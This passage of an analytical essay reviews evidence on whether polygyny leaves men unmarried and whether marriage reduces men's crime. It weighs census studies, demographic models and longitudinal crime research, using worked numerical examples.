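Monogamy can also leave large reproductive differences among men. If land or cattle strongly affect how many children survive, a rich man will raise more children than a poor man even if each has one wife. Among the mammals in the sample, the eight monogamous species had more reproductive skew in both sexes than the polygynous ones. Polygyny, meanwhile, adds little to men's lifetime reproductive skew if only a few men practise it, or if most men eventually marry several wives.

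Broad categories may hide an effect that depends on how common polygyny is. Ross and colleagues had a continuous measure of the share of women with co-wives for 19 societies, and in those societies men's reproductive skew did increase with polygyny. Together with the evidence from Utah, this suggests that a ban has little effect on skew unless many men have several wives.

Ross and colleagues rank care from both parents above monogamous institutions as a cause of humans' low skew. They give no percentages, but their comparisons allow a rough check. In the 14 societies where polygyny is normal, the gap in skew between the sexes is 0.80 smaller than in polygynous mammals. That difference is about six times the 0.13 between those societies and the ones with imposed monogamy, and a ban on polygyny cannot explain it because the 14 societies have no ban.

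The explanation from parental care also has problems. If a father's resources were important enough to produce monogamy without any rule, the model used by Ross and colleagues would usually predict high skew in both sexes, as in the monogamous mammals, but humans have low skew. Ross and colleagues also find that skew hardly varies between foragers, herders, farmers and people in market economies, despite large differences in wealth, which they interpret as evidence that social norms limit polygyny. These norms need not ban it, though. Half of the 16 herding societies in the sample routinely practise polygyny, so something other than a one-wife rule must keep skew low there. Ross and colleagues could not identify the cause because they lacked data on each household's wealth.

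### Remarriage, concubines and missing men

A lifetime count of children does not distinguish a man who had two wives at once from a man who remarried, although only the first can leave another man without a wife. It also does not distinguish a man who waits until 40 to marry and then has four children from one who marries at 22 and has four, although according to the theory the years of waiting should be the dangerous ones.

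Mark Dyble's comparison of full and half siblings has the same limitation. Nautilus' *How Monogamous Are Humans Actually?* (2025) reports that humans ranked seventh of 35 species, with 66 per cent full siblings, below the Eurasian beaver and above the white-handed gibbon. The California deermouse ranked first, with 100 per cent. If a man has three children with each of two wives, 6 of the 15 sibling pairs are full siblings and 9 are half siblings, whether he married the women together or one after the other. A society where everyone marries twice could therefore have many half siblings without any skew among men.

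Genetic data, which Dyble used in part, have one advantage over genealogies because they identify the biological father. Written records usually give the husband, and in a small community a single wrong entry can change the result a great deal. In the example of four men, suppose the bachelor was the real father of one of the six children credited to the man with two wives. The men's totals would then be 5, 4, 2 and 1, and Im/If would be 1 instead of 2. Marriage records can just as easily make men look more equal than they were, if rich men had children with concubines, as in Rome, or with other men's wives.

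Mistaken paternity is rare in most societies, so the error in a large sample should be modest. Ross and colleagues, whose data are mostly self-reported, mention the Himba of southern Africa as an exception, because many Himba women openly have partners outside marriage. Polygyny there may produce less inequality among men than the marriages suggest.

Childless men are a more serious problem, because families have little reason to record a man who left no descendants. If the bachelor in the example disappears from the records, the remaining men have 6, 4 and 2 children, and Im/If drops from 2 to 0.6. Men then appear more equal than women because the least successful man is missing. The theory predicts that men like him will turn to crime, so a test of the next link has to count unmarried men directly. Im/If was high in Utah, but Gaddy and colleagues found that in the 1880 census the counties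 with Mormon polygyny had proportionally fewer never-married men in their twenties than the rest of the West.

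## Census evidence on whether polygyny leaves men unmarried

The best-known argument that polygyny leaves men unmarried starts from an imaginary society rather than a count of unmarried men. Henrich and colleagues describe a society of 20 men and 20 women in which the top five men have 13 wives between them, the next seven have one each, and the bottom eight have none. The amount of polygyny looks modest, since most of the married men have one wife and only two have more than two, but 40 per cent of the men have nobody to marry.

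The result is simple arithmetic. Suppose a society has S women for every man, a share p of the men have several wives, and those men average w wives each. If every woman marries, the share of men without a wife is

1 − S + p × (w − 1)

In the imaginary society, S is 1, p is 0.25 and w is 2.6, which gives 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40. When there are equal numbers of men and women, each additional wife a man marries leaves another man unmarried.

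Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men*, point out that whether polygyny leaves men unmarried depends on how many men and women are looking for a spouse. If 40 men and 50 women are looking, ten men can marry two women each and the other 30 men can still marry one each. With 60 women, four men could have six wives each and the other 36 could still marry.

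These examples assume a large surplus of women, and the first also has less polygyny than the society of 20 men. If that society had 25 women, the same 1.25 women per man as in the first example, the top five men would still take 13 of them. That would leave 12 women for the other 15 men, so three men would stay single instead of eight. It would take 28 women for every man to have a wife. A surplus of women reduces the number of unmarried men, but whether it leaves none depends on how many wives the leading men take.

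### The comparison of countries

Henrich and colleagues also looked for the effect in national statistics, using Kanazawa and Still's data on 157 countries. Kanazawa and Still had scored each culture in an encyclopedia from 0, for general monogamy, to 3, for general polygyny, and averaged the scores within each country, weighted by population. Henrich and colleagues regressed the percentage of men over 15 who were unmarried in 1990 on these averages, controlling for income per person, inequality, population density, democracy, and whether the country was in Africa or Asia.

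In the simplest version of the analysis, which covers 128 countries, each one-point rise in the polygyny score was associated with 3.0 more percentage points of unmarried men. With all the controls included, which was possible for only 86 countries, the figure dropped to 1.7 points with a standard error of 1.0, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Across the versions, a rise in the score from 0 to 3 implies 5 to 11 more percentage points of unmarried men. Henrich and colleagues describe this as an increase of 13 to 27 per cent, which must refer to growth in the pool of unmarried men, not a share of all men. They caution against putting much confidence in the result because the polygyny score is crude, the inequality data are incomplete and country averages limit what anyone can infer.

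The regression's outcome, the share of men over 15 who are unmarried, depends on how many men are in their teens and early twenties, whatever the marriage system. Suppose every man marries at 25 and nobody dies between 15 and 65. In a population of constant size, a fifth of the men in that age range are single. In a population that grows by 3 per cent a year, a third are. This 13-point difference comes entirely from population growth, yet it is larger than the whole effect in the regression. Highly polygynous countries tend to have young populations. In the figures that Henrich and colleagues take from Tertilt, women there have 6.8 children on average, compared with 4.6 in monogamous countries at tropical latitudes. The regression has no control for age structure, although the controls for income and for Africa may capture some of it.

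In Tertilt's data, women in the 28 highly polygynous countries first married at 19.9 on average, and men were 6.4 years older at their own first marriage, so men first married at about 26.3. In the 58 monogamous countries, women first married at 25.0 and men were 2.8 years older, so men first married at about 27.8. Men in the polygynous countries therefore married slightly earlier. This does not rule out a shortage of wives, because the countries differ in many other ways and an average age at marriage omits men who never marry. But it suggests that the regression result reflected young populations at least as much as it reflected men who could not find a wife.

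### Where extra brides come from

About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so any surplus of brides has to arise after birth. Henrich and colleagues write that among foragers, hunting accidents and violence often leave fewer older men than women, and polygyny absorbs the difference. Gaddy and colleagues built a more general model. They assume constant birth and death rates, no migration, and an average of 2.5 wives per polygynous man, and they take death rates from the United Nations' model life tables. They compare the number of living men at a given age with the number of living women at the age of those men's wives. This gives the largest share of men who can have several wives while every other man of the same age still has one.

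Five variables change the answer:

- **Population growth.** In a growing population, each year's births outnumber the last, so younger women come from larger birth cohorts than older men.
- **The age gap between spouses.** A larger gap takes men further into those larger cohorts. It also means that brides have lived through fewer years in which they could have died.
- **Men's life expectancy.** When lives are short, more of the deaths that separate the sexes happen before or around the age of marriage.
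- **Women's advantage in life expectancy.** If women outlive men, more brides than grooms survive.
- **The men's own age.** Older men have fewer surviving competitors, so there is more room for polygyny if men add wives as they age.

If a population grows by 2 per cent a year and men marry women ten years younger, the brides' cohort is 1.02^10 = 1.22 times as large as the grooms'. Dividing by 1.05, because more boys are born than girls, leaves 1.16 brides per groom. Each polygynous man has 1.5 more wives than a monogamous man, so the surplus allows 0.16 / 1.5, or about 11 per cent, of men to be polygynous. The full model gives 12.1 per cent for men aged 45 when both sexes have a life expectancy of 66. Most of the difference comes from deaths, because the men are ten years older and more of them have died.

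Before deaths are counted, growth and the age gap raise the number of brides per groom in this example only when combined. If spouses are the same age, growth makes no difference because both come from the same cohort. If the population is not growing, men who marry women ten years younger are marrying into a cohort the same size as their own. In either case, the surplus of boys leaves about 0.95 brides per groom.

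Henrich and colleagues concede in their supplement that rapid growth, combined with brides much younger than their husbands, can prevent a pool of unmarried men, but they object that rapid growth cannot last. A population growing at 2 per cent a year is seven times as large after a century. The first three rows of the table are cases from Gaddy and colleagues. To show how far the objection applies, the last two rows remove growth from the second and third cases by dividing the number of women per man by 1.22.

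| Annual growth | Life expectancy, men / women | Age gap | Men's age | Women per man | Men who can have 2.5 wives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 / 50 | None | 25 | 1.01 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 30 / 38 | 10 years | 45 | 1.78 | 52.3% |
| 2% | 66 / 66 | 10 years | 45 | 1.18 | 12.1% |
| None | 30 / 38 | 10 years | 45 | 1.46 | About 31% |
| None | 66 / 66 | 10 years | 45 | 0.97 | None |

The objection holds for the population with long lives, where polygyny without growth requires some men to stay single. It fails for the population with very short lives, which could sustain a good deal of polygyny among older men at a constant size. No country today has a life expectancy near 30, but the theory of imposed monogamy concerns ancient and medieval societies, where lives were short. It is hard to know whether women in those societies outlived men by anything like eight years.

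Gaddy and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa, the region with by far the most polygyny, broadly has the conditions that favour polygyny in their model. They also think the model underestimates how much polygyny a population can sustain, because it matches people only by age and sex, while real matches also depend on wealth, education and status. I am less sure, because the model counts every living woman of the right age as a possible wife. Some women never marry and some widows do not remarry, so fewer wives are actually available.

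The model also poses a problem for anyone using it against the theory that polygyny breeds crime. If women marry at 18 and the age gap is ten years, men marry at 28, so although no man stays single for life, every man is single for most of his twenties. Under monogamy, the same population would have enough brides with a gap of only about two and a half years, since 1.02^2.5 is roughly 1.05. A ban on polygyny could therefore let men marry at 20 or 21 if women still married at 18, or let women wait until 25 or 26 if men still married at 28. Tertilt's figures look more like the second outcome, because women in the monogamous countries marry five years later and men marry no earlier.

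### The 74 censuses

Gaddy and colleagues used 84.1 million individual records from 74 censuses, taken in 30 countries between 1969 and 2016. Twenty of the countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, five are in North Africa and the Middle East, four are in South and Southeast Asia, and the last is Papua New Guinea. The records cover 11,943 localities. Gaddy and colleagues compared localities within the same census, which avoids many of the problems of comparing whole countries.

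The main analysis measured polygyny as the share of married men over 20 who had more than one wife. The outcome was the share of men in their twenties who had never married, chosen because research on conflict mostly concerns young men. Using one age group also avoids most of the problem with age structure in the 2012 regression. A few of the 74 separate tests would come out significant by chance, so the analysis corrected for the number of tests.

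Polygyny was associated with significantly more unmarried men in 6 of the 74 censuses and with significantly fewer in 34. The other 34 showed no clear association. In the most recent census from each country, the association was positive in 2 and negative in 15. Among the countries with a positive association, only Mozambique had one in every census. Burkina Faso, Malawi and South Africa each had other censuses with no significant association.

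Gaddy and colleagues then repeated the analysis in 116,424 ways, changing the definitions, age ranges and statistical tests. Negative censuses outnumbered positive ones in all but 28 versions, and in no version were more than 18 per cent of the censuses positive. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one convenient choice of method. The large number of versions adds less evidence than it might seem to, because they all use the same census records. If those records miss some polygynous marriages, running more versions does little to correct the error.

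Gaddy and colleagues tested whether a shortage of men in polygynous places, for instance because many had died or moved away, explained the negative associations. When they controlled for the local sex ratio in various age ranges, the negative coefficients shrank by a median of at most 18 per cent, so most of the pattern has some other cause.

Polygyny and the share of men who are single can be negatively associated even if polygyny leaves some men unmarried. Suppose that 60 per cent of men in their twenties are single in the towns, where nobody is polygynous. People in the villages marry younger, so only 40 per cent would be single there without polygyny. Polygyny raises the figure to 45 per cent, which is still lower than in the towns.

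### The Mormon case

Nineteenth-century Utah has supplied evidence for both sides. The 45 rich and 45 poor Mormon household heads whose surviving children Henrich and colleagues compared came from a study by Heath and Hadley, who took the rich men from the wealthiest 2 per cent of the community and the poor men, all of them married, from the poorest 16 per cent. The rich men had 120 wives and the poor men 63. Henrich and colleagues reason that 183 wives for 90 husbands implies about 93 men with no wife. (The count does not fit the average of 3.2 wives that they also report for the rich men, which would make 144 wives. A total of 120 is 2.7 each.)

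Inferring from the number of wives per husband that other men went unmarried assumes equal numbers of men and women, which nobody had established. The inference also treats the 90 men in the sample as typical of the community, but half of them came from its richest 2 per cent. Weighting each group by its real size lowers the average from 2.0 wives per husband to about 1.5. Heath and Hadley sampled only married men, so their data cannot show how many men stayed single.

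Broader samples show less polygyny. Smith and Kunz found in 1976 that 28 per cent of the men in their sample had more than one wife, and that 68 per cent of those men had only two, according to *Volf reviews demographics of 19th century Mormon polygamy*. If the other men had one wife each, this comes to about 1.4 wives per husband. With equal numbers of men and women and no remarriage, that would still leave 29 per cent of men without a wife. Bitton and Lambson (2012), in *Demographic Limits of Nineteenth-Century Mormon Polygyny*, estimate that 15 to 20 per cent of Mormon men and 25 to 30 per cent of Mormon women lived in plural marriages.

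Researchers can use the 1880 US census to look for men whom polygyny left unmarried. It predates the Edmunds Act of 1882, so the federal campaign had not yet done much to suppress polygyny. Gaddy and colleagues used 26 million records from 2,475 counties, of which 24, including 21 in Utah, had evidence of Mormon polygyny. The share of men in their twenties who had never married was lower in those 24 counties than in the rest of the West, the Midwest and the Northeast, and higher than in the South.

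Frontier areas attracted many single men, so the rest of the West is a poor comparison by itself. But the result also holds in a fairer comparison. In 19 of the 24 counties, fewer men in their twenties were single than the average for other counties with the same ratio of men to women at that age. The main limitation is that the census does not reliably identify polygynous households, so Gaddy and colleagues could only sort counties by whether they had Mormon polygyny. They could not test whether the Mormon counties with the most polygyny also had the most bachelors.

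### Norms that favour marriage

If neither the sex ratio nor chance explains why so many men in polygynous places are married, something else must lead people there to marry. Gaddy and colleagues propose that communities with a lot of polygyny also have strong norms in favour of marriage, and that these norms raise the marriage rate by more than polygyny lowers it. They compare this to China, where a smaller share of men stay unmarried than in Japan or Taiwan, even though sex-selective abortion has reduced the number of women.

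Some of the evidence is indirect. In Kenya in the 1980s, men and women in highly polygynous communities wanted larger families than people elsewhere. A later study that did not separate the sexes found the same pattern across 29 African countries. Across 38 African countries, those with more polygyny had fewer men who were childless at 40. This last result is the most relevant, since a man who never married because of polygyny would usually be childless at 40. It reveals little about whether men had to wait to marry.

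Their account of the United States is similar. Mormons placed a high value on marriage and children. In the South, where even fewer young men were single, white women had few chances of paid work, and the deaths of so many men in the Civil War had made women anxious about finding a husband. This is plausible, but it gives each region a separate reason after the fact. The explanation needs a measure of how strongly people felt they ought to marry that is independent of how many did.

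Gaddy and colleagues say the explanation still needs systematic testing. They suggest that rural life may account for both the marriage norms and the polygyny, because polygyny is more common in the African countryside and city life seems to weaken the pressure to marry. If so, moving to a city would affect a man's marriage prospects more than polygyny does. The census associations would then resemble the example of the towns and villages, and would understate how many men polygyny itself keeps single.

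### Deng's case for a delay

Deng, an economist at Oxford, accepts that polygyny need not create permanent bachelors, but he argues that Gaddy and colleagues measured polygyny and analysed the censuses in ways that hid its effect on young men.

The share of husbands with several wives does not show how many wives they have. If 20 of 100 husbands have two wives each and the rest have one, there are 1.2 wives per husband. If the same 20 have five wives each, there are 1.8, and far more men must remain unmarried, but the share of polygynous husbands is 20 per cent in both cases. Deng therefore uses the ratio of currently married women to currently married men, which rises with both the number of polygynous men and the number of wives they have.

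He also argues that the census records miss many polygynous marriages. IPUMS, the archive that supplied the data, identifies these marriages by linking women to the same husband within a household. In sub-Saharan Africa, co-wives often live in separate dwellings within one compound, so a census that treats each dwelling as a household will record some of these marriages as monogamous or list no husband for the wife. The wife-husband ratio avoids this problem because it does not require matching wives to husbands.

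Deng also argues that Gaddy and colleagues' analysis had too little statistical power. They ran a separate regression for each census, often with fewer than 50 localities, which makes a real effect easy to miss. Deng pooled the censuses instead, giving each its own baseline but assuming that polygyny has the same effect in all of them.

Missed marriages and small samples can explain why many censuses show no association. They are a much weaker explanation for the 34 censuses that show a significantly negative one, unless the errors follow a particular pattern. Gaddy and colleagues also found that their results did not vary systematically with the number of localities, although one would expect them to if small samples were hiding a positive effect. Deng's case therefore depends more on his other measure and on his controls for average schooling, population density and the adult sex ratio.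 He uses schooling as a proxy for marriage norms, which would otherwise hide the effect, as in the example of towns and villages.

Using the wife-husband ratio, he reports that most of the separate census coefficients are positive for men aged 20 to 29, and that the controls strengthen them. In the pooled results, which cover ages 15 to 49 in five-year groups, a higher ratio strongly predicts more never-married men at ages 15 to 29, most of all at 20 to 24. The effect shrinks to near zero by ages 40 to 49. This is the pattern we would expect if polygyny delays men's marriages, because men shut out of marriage for good would still be never-married in their forties.

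Later marriage can add many single men without creating any permanent bachelors. Suppose 100 men turn 20 each year. If they all marry at 24, there are 400 single men in their twenties at any time, and if they all marry at 27, there are 700. Deng argues that these extra years matter because the proposed links between polygyny and conflict depend mainly on young unmarried men.

Deng's letter is unclear about which censuses he used. He writes in the text that he used 58 censuses in 30 countries and that data for Nigeria were unavailable, but the caption to his first figure gives 64 censuses in 27 countries. Dropping censuses that lack control data cannot explain the difference, because a subset of the 64 could not cover more than 27 countries. The original study covered 30 countries, so without Nigeria there should be at most 29. The discrepancy may be a slip in the text, and it does not show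 that the estimates are wrong. Deng has published his data and code, so anyone can check.

A more important weakness of the wife-husband ratio is that it rises when husbands leave to work elsewhere, as does the share of remaining men who have never married, even if nobody is polygynous. A locality with 100 married couples and 50 never-married men has one wife per husband, and a third of its men have never married. If 20 of the husbands leave without their wives, the locality has 1.25 wives per husband, and 38 per cent of the remaining men have never married. Controlling for the sex ratio should remove some of this false association, which makes that control important to Deng's case.

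### The answer from Gaddy and colleagues

In *Reply to Deng*, Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2026) object to Deng's control for the sex ratio. Polygyny probably influences which men and women move away, so it may affect bachelorhood partly by changing the sex ratio. Holding the ratio constant would then remove part of the effect Deng wants to measure.

Their point about migration also complicates their own comparison of localities. If young men who cannot find wives leave polygynous villages for the towns, the census counts them as single men in places with little polygyny, and the villages appear to have few bachelors. Controlling for the sex ratio where men now live only partly fixes this, since the migrants still raise the count of single men in the towns.

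The objection to controlling for schooling is that polygyny and bachelorhood may both affect how long people stay in school, and controlling for a shared effect of two things can create an association between them. Suppose schooling is low wherever polygyny is common or young men marry early. Among places with little schooling, those without polygyny must be the ones where men marry early, so polygyny will seem to go with later marriage even if it has no effect on when men marry. This would bias the estimate in Deng's favour. Still, most people finish school before they marry, so schooling is more likely to influence men's marriages than the reverse. Leaving schooling out seems at least as risky as including it.

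Gaddy and colleagues also reject the pooled estimate because it averages over places where polygyny should have different effects. In their model, polygyny leaves men single only where it is too common for the surplus of brides to offset it. They value the wife-husband ratio but say that it merely reproduces the unadjusted results on which they base their argument. That is hard to reconcile with Deng's report that most of his coefficients are positive, but readers should be able to settle this point too with his published code.

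Their main answer, though, is that they wanted to know whether polygyny matters for bachelorhood in practice. The unadjusted association is often negative, which they take to show that knowing how much polygyny a place has tells you little about how many single men it has. It should tell you even less about violence, at least through this route. They also doubt that a few years of waiting has the effects Deng suggests. If men in polygynous communities normally marry between 25 and 30, earlier than in the West, it is not obvious that they would join an armed group in the meantime.

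The models of risk-taking give this last argument some support, because a man who expects to marry at 27 has something to lose and should be more cautious than one who expects never to marry. Delaying marriage could still matter if young men care much more about the next few years than about later ones.

The two sides of the debate over bachelorhood are partly answering different questions. Gaddy and colleagues have shown that places with more polygyny usually do not have more single young men, and that polygyny need not leave any man single for life. The claim about imposed monogamy requires comparing a society with polygyny to the same society without it. Deng attempts that comparison, and the resulting estimates make a delay in young men's marriages plausible, but they depend on disputed controls and on a ratio that absent husbands can distort.

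### Evidence that could settle it

Better data could come from a survey that asked each man when he first married, how many wives he has and where he lived at 15. Researchers could then count co-wives who live in separate dwellings, keep absent husbands in the sample and assign migrant bachelors to the villages they left. If the survey also asked parents or unmarried teenagers when a man ought to marry, researchers could test the norms-based explanation without inferring the norms from the marriages.

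An enforced ban that reached some provinces before others would be even more informative, because norms in favour of marriage would probably change more slowly than the law. Researchers could follow men who reached marriageable age before and after the ban in each province. If Deng is right, men would marry earlier after the ban, but the share still single at 45 would barely change. If polygyny matters as little as Gaddy and colleagues think, neither the age at marriage nor that share should change much. A large fall in the share still single at 45 would support the stronger claim of Henrich and colleagues that polygyny keeps many men from ever marrying.

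## Does marriage make men less likely to commit crime?

The argument from male competition requires that being unmarried makes men commit more crime. Married men are less likely to commit murder, robbery and rape, and Henrich and colleagues report that the gap remains after researchers control for age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. But the gap proves little about whether marriage reduces crime, because researchers cannot assign marriage at random, as King, Massoglia and Macmillan (2007) point out in *The context of marriage and crime*. A woman or her parents may turn down a man who steals or fights, and such a man may be less interested in marrying.

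An invented example shows how large a gap this can create. Suppose that, of 1,000 men, half are steady and half are reckless. Each year 5 per cent of the steady men and 25 per cent of the reckless men commit a crime, whether or not they are married. If 80 per cent of the steady men and 20 per cent of the reckless men marry, 9 per cent of husbands commit a crime each year, compared with 21 per cent of bachelors, even though marriage has not changed anyone's behaviour.

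Men who commit less crime may be more likely to marry, a problem researchers call selection into marriage. Barnes and colleagues (2014) note that research in this area has assumed that marriage affects crime but not the reverse. Danish records suggest that crime also affects marriage. Andersen, Andersen and Skov (2015), in *Effect of Marriage and Spousal Criminality on Recidivism*, studied men with at least one past conviction. Those who went on to marry averaged 0.08 convictions in the previous year, compared with 0.21 for those who stayed single.

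### Each man as his own control

A better method follows the same men for years and compares each man's offending when he is married with his offending when he is not. Anything about him that stays constant, such as his childhood or a lasting temperament, cannot explain a difference between the two periods. In the invented example, this method correctly shows no effect of marriage, because every man offends at the same rate before and after his wedding.

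In *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?* (2006), Sampson, Laub and Wimer studied 475 men from central Boston, born between 1924 and 1932, who had been delinquent as boys. A man was about 35 per cent less likely to commit a crime when he was married. The estimate was similar for all 475 men between the ages of 17 and 32 and for the 52 men followed to age 70, who provide the study's only evidence on later life.

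Most of the men married more than once, so the researchers could also see what happened when a marriage ended. Henrich and colleagues report that offending rose again after divorce or the death of a wife, which suggests that the men had not simply grown out of crime. The rise after divorce is weak evidence that marriage itself reduces crime, because a man's drinking or arrest may be why his wife left. Widowhood would be a better test, because a man's crimes seldom cause it, but the reported result combines widowed and divorced men.

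Horney, Osgood and Marshall (1995) used a similar method with prison inmates in Nebraska. According to Henrich and colleagues, living with a wife roughly halved the probability that a man committed a crime. The reduction was largest for assault and smallest for property crime. It was about as large as the effect of entering school and much larger than the effect of parole or probation. These estimates control for drug and alcohol use, so they may understate the total effect of marriage if it also reduces drinking and drug use.

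The Nebraska men did not commit less crime when they lived with a girlfriend. This is hard to explain if competition for mates drives crime, because a man with a live-in partner already has a mate. Perhaps marriage adds a commitment that cohabitation lacks, or perhaps the men who married were the ones who were ready to change. Savolainen (2009) found the reverse in Finland, where offending fell with cohabitation but not with marriage. Finnish couples usually live together before they marry, so any benefit of the relationship would appear before the wedding.

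### Settling down before the wedding

Using each man as his own control does not solve the problem if he changes for reasons unrelated to marriage. Suppose a reckless man calms down at 27 and marries at 29. His chance of committing a crime averages 19 per cent a year from 22 to 28 and 5 per cent a year after the wedding. Marriage would appear to have cut his chance of offending by almost three-quarters, even though it had no effect. His calmer behaviour may even be why his wife agreed to marry him.

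Bjerk calls this "dynamic selection" in *How Much Can We Trust Causal Interpretations of Fixed-Effects Estimators*. Using an American survey of young people, he shows that it can be large for crime, and that more advanced methods can make it worse. Sampson and colleagues used one of these methods, inverse probability weighting, which gives extra weight to the married years of men whose recorded history made marriage unlikely. It cannot adjust for a change in attitude that the records don't show.

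One way to check for this problem is to look at when offending falls. *Understanding the Marriage Effect* (Lyngstad and Skardhamar, 2013) used police and population registers for 120,821 Norwegian men who first married between 1995 and 2001. It estimated the odds that a man committed at least one offence in each year from five years before his wedding to five years after. The table gives these estimates as odds relative to the wedding year, when about 2 per cent of those who married at 30 committed an offence.

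| Time from wedding | Any offence | Serious crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years before | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 3 years before | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 1 year before | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Wedding year | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 year after | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 3 years after | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| 5 years after | 1.12 | 1.26 |

Offending fell steadily before the wedding and rose slightly afterwards, with a larger rise for serious crime. Lyngstad and Skardhamar also analysed the same data the way most earlier studies had, with a single comparison between married and unmarried years. This made marriage seem to lower the odds of any offence by about 22 per cent and of serious crime by about 5 per cent.

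The Norwegian figures have limitations too. Lyngstad and Skardhamar controlled for a man's age at his wedding but not for the ten years he aged during the study, so part of the fall is probably ordinary ageing. But ageing should have kept lowering offending after the wedding, and offending did not fall any further. They suggest this is because crime-prone men marry during an unusually calm period and later drift back towards their normal behaviour. If so, the wedding year is a poor baseline. The study also has no unmarried comparison group, so it cannot show whether these men would have committed more crimes had they stayed single.

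Massenkoff and Rose (2024), in *Family Formation and Crime*, accounted for ageing by comparing men who married with men of the same age who married one to five years later. They linked Washington State records of arrests, births and marriages for 243,570 husbands, all of whom had a child with their wife at some point. The two groups had similar arrest rates until about two years before the wedding. The arrest rate of the men about to marry then fell steadily by about 50 per cent before the wedding and was flat afterwards. Ageing cannot explain most of this decline, because men of the same age who married later did not yet show it.

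Both studies are strong evidence that the wedding itself has little effect on crime in modern Norway or Washington. They are weaker evidence against the theory of male competition, which concerns a man's prospects of having a wife. A man who has found a partner already has something to lose, so the theory also predicts that he will become more cautious during courtship. Neither dataset shows when couples met, so neither can show whether men settled down because they had found a partner or settled down first and then found one.

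The wedding may also have mattered more in the past. Laub, Nagin and Sampson (1998) studied men from the same Boston project who had been delinquent as boys. They found no statistically significant fall in offending before marriage and a decline afterwards, although they covered only two years before the wedding and three years after it. Most of these men married in the 1950s and early 1960s, when almost everyone married, and married young. Ancient and medieval societies probably resembled that period more than they resembled Norway in the 1990s, where many couples lived together and had children before marrying.

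*Does marriage reduce crime?* (Skardhamar and colleagues, 2015), a review with the same title as the Boston study, examined 58 studies. Most reported that people committed less crime after they married, more consistently for men than for women, but none established that marriage was the cause. Only a few looked at when crime fell, and in some of those it fell before the marriage.

### Similar men and brothers

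Andersen and colleagues in Denmark tried to separate the effect of marriage from selection by matching each husband with a similar bachelor. They started with 102,839 men who had a conviction and had never married by the end of 2000. Between 2001 and 2004, 9,575 of them married. The researchers estimated each man's chance of marrying from his age, income, education, children, years of cohabitation and convictions in each of the last three years, among other things. Then they paired each husband with the unmarried man whose estimated chance was closest.

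Before matching, the husbands were 8 percentage points less likely than the bachelors to reoffend within a year. After matching, the difference was 2 points, so selection accounted for about three-quarters of the original gap. Matching on recent convictions partly answers the objection about settling down, because it compares husbands whose offending had already fallen with bachelors whose offending had also fallen.

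The remaining 2 points could understate or overstate a wife's effect. Because Andersen and colleagues also matched men on years of cohabitation, their figure mostly measures what a wedding adds to a relationship and leaves out much of the benefit of having a partner. On the other hand, they calculate that an unmeasured factor would overturn the result if it more than doubled a man's odds of marrying. They regard this as reassuring, but having a serious girlfriend he does not yet live with could easily raise a man's odds that much.

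Comparing relatives is another way to reduce selection, since they share some of their genes and often their upbringing. In *The role of marriage in criminal recidivism* (2017), Kendler, Larsson Lönn and colleagues used this approach to study 239,328 Swedish men who had been convicted before the age of 20 and were still unmarried at that age. They concluded that the protective effect of marriage was "likely largely causal" and stronger for those whose family background put them at high risk of crime. Their design is good at ruling out differences between families, but one brother can still settle down earlier than another and marry for that reason, and even identical twins could differ in this way.

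### How marriage could reduce crime

Researchers have proposed several ways in which a wife might make a man less likely to offend:

- **Supervision.** She keeps track of what he does and objects to crime.
- **Companions.** He spends less time with male friends who break the law.
- **Something to lose.** Prison or injury would cost him his family.
- **Testosterone.** Marriage lowers his level of the hormone.

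Evidence on supervision comes mostly from comparing men with different kinds of wives. In the Danish study, men who married a woman with a conviction in the previous five years were 11 percentage points more likely to reoffend than similar men whose wives had none. Only 309 men had such wives, and the gap was smaller with other time windows, at 8 points for convictions in the previous two years and 6 points for the previous eight years. A Norwegian register study by Skardhamar, Monsbakken and Lyngstad found that offending fell more sharply among men who married a convicted woman, although Andersen and colleagues suspect that selection explains this. Studies also tend to find larger effects in close marriages, but this is weak evidence for supervision because a husband's crimes can make a marriage unhappy.

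The explanation that marriage reduces crime by changing men's companions has the most direct support. Andersen and colleagues cite three studies, including one by the sociologist Mark Warr, in which changes in men's relations with their friends accounted for the whole apparent effect of marriage. A fourth, by Maume and colleagues, found that marriage still had an effect after accounting for changes in the number of delinquent friends. Marriage can also bring men into contact with criminals. Lars Højsgaard Andersen, in *How Delinquent Brothers-in-Law Undo the Crime-Fighting Benefits of Marriage*, reports that newly married Danish men were more likely to offend if their wife's brother was a criminal.

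The idea that a husband has something to lose is the closest to the theory of male competition, but studies of marriage can hardly test it because men's behaviour changes gradually. Pregnancy allows a better test because it has a clear start. Massenkoff and Rose found that first-time fathers' arrests for property, drug and drink-driving offences fell by about 20 per cent. Most of the fall came six to seven months before the birth, when many men learn of the pregnancy, and arrests did not decline before conception. A man who was slowly settling down would be unlikely to change so abruptly.

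They also compared unmarried men whose child was born alive with unmarried men whose child was stillborn. Among the fathers of living children, the chance of arrest for these offences fell by about 17 per cent of the average rate. The comparison includes only 1,380 fathers of stillborn children, and grief may affect their behaviour.

Monthly arrests for domestic violence, however, rose from below 10 per 10,000 men just before pregnancy to about 15 just after the birth, which cancelled half of the fall in other arrests. Arrests for domestic violence also spiked around weddings. Unmarried men accounted for almost all of the lasting fall in other crimes, so men in Washington did not need to marry for fatherhood to reduce their offending. But where few children are born outside marriage, a man without a wife would usually have no child either, and so would miss this change.

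Testosterone is the most speculative route, as Henrich and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that marriage lowers testosterone in monogamous societies but not in polygynous ones, perhaps because a polygynous husband can still compete for another wife. If so, estimates from monogamous countries would overstate how much marriage calms men where polygyny is legal. All the studies of individual men described here come from the United States or the Nordic countries, so they cannot test this.

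### From one man to a whole society

A reliable estimate of how marriage affects one man is not enough to show how a marriage rule affects a society's crime, because that also depends on how many men the rule allows to marry. Suppose that 10 per cent of unmarried men commit a crime each year and that marriage lowers this by 35 per cent, to 6.5 per cent. If polygyny raises the share of single men from 40 to 45 per cent, the number of offenders rises by only about 2 per cent. If it raises the share from zero to 40 per cent, as in the imaginary society of 20 men, the number rises by about 22 per cent. The census evidence on bachelors therefore matters at least as much as the size of the marriage effect.

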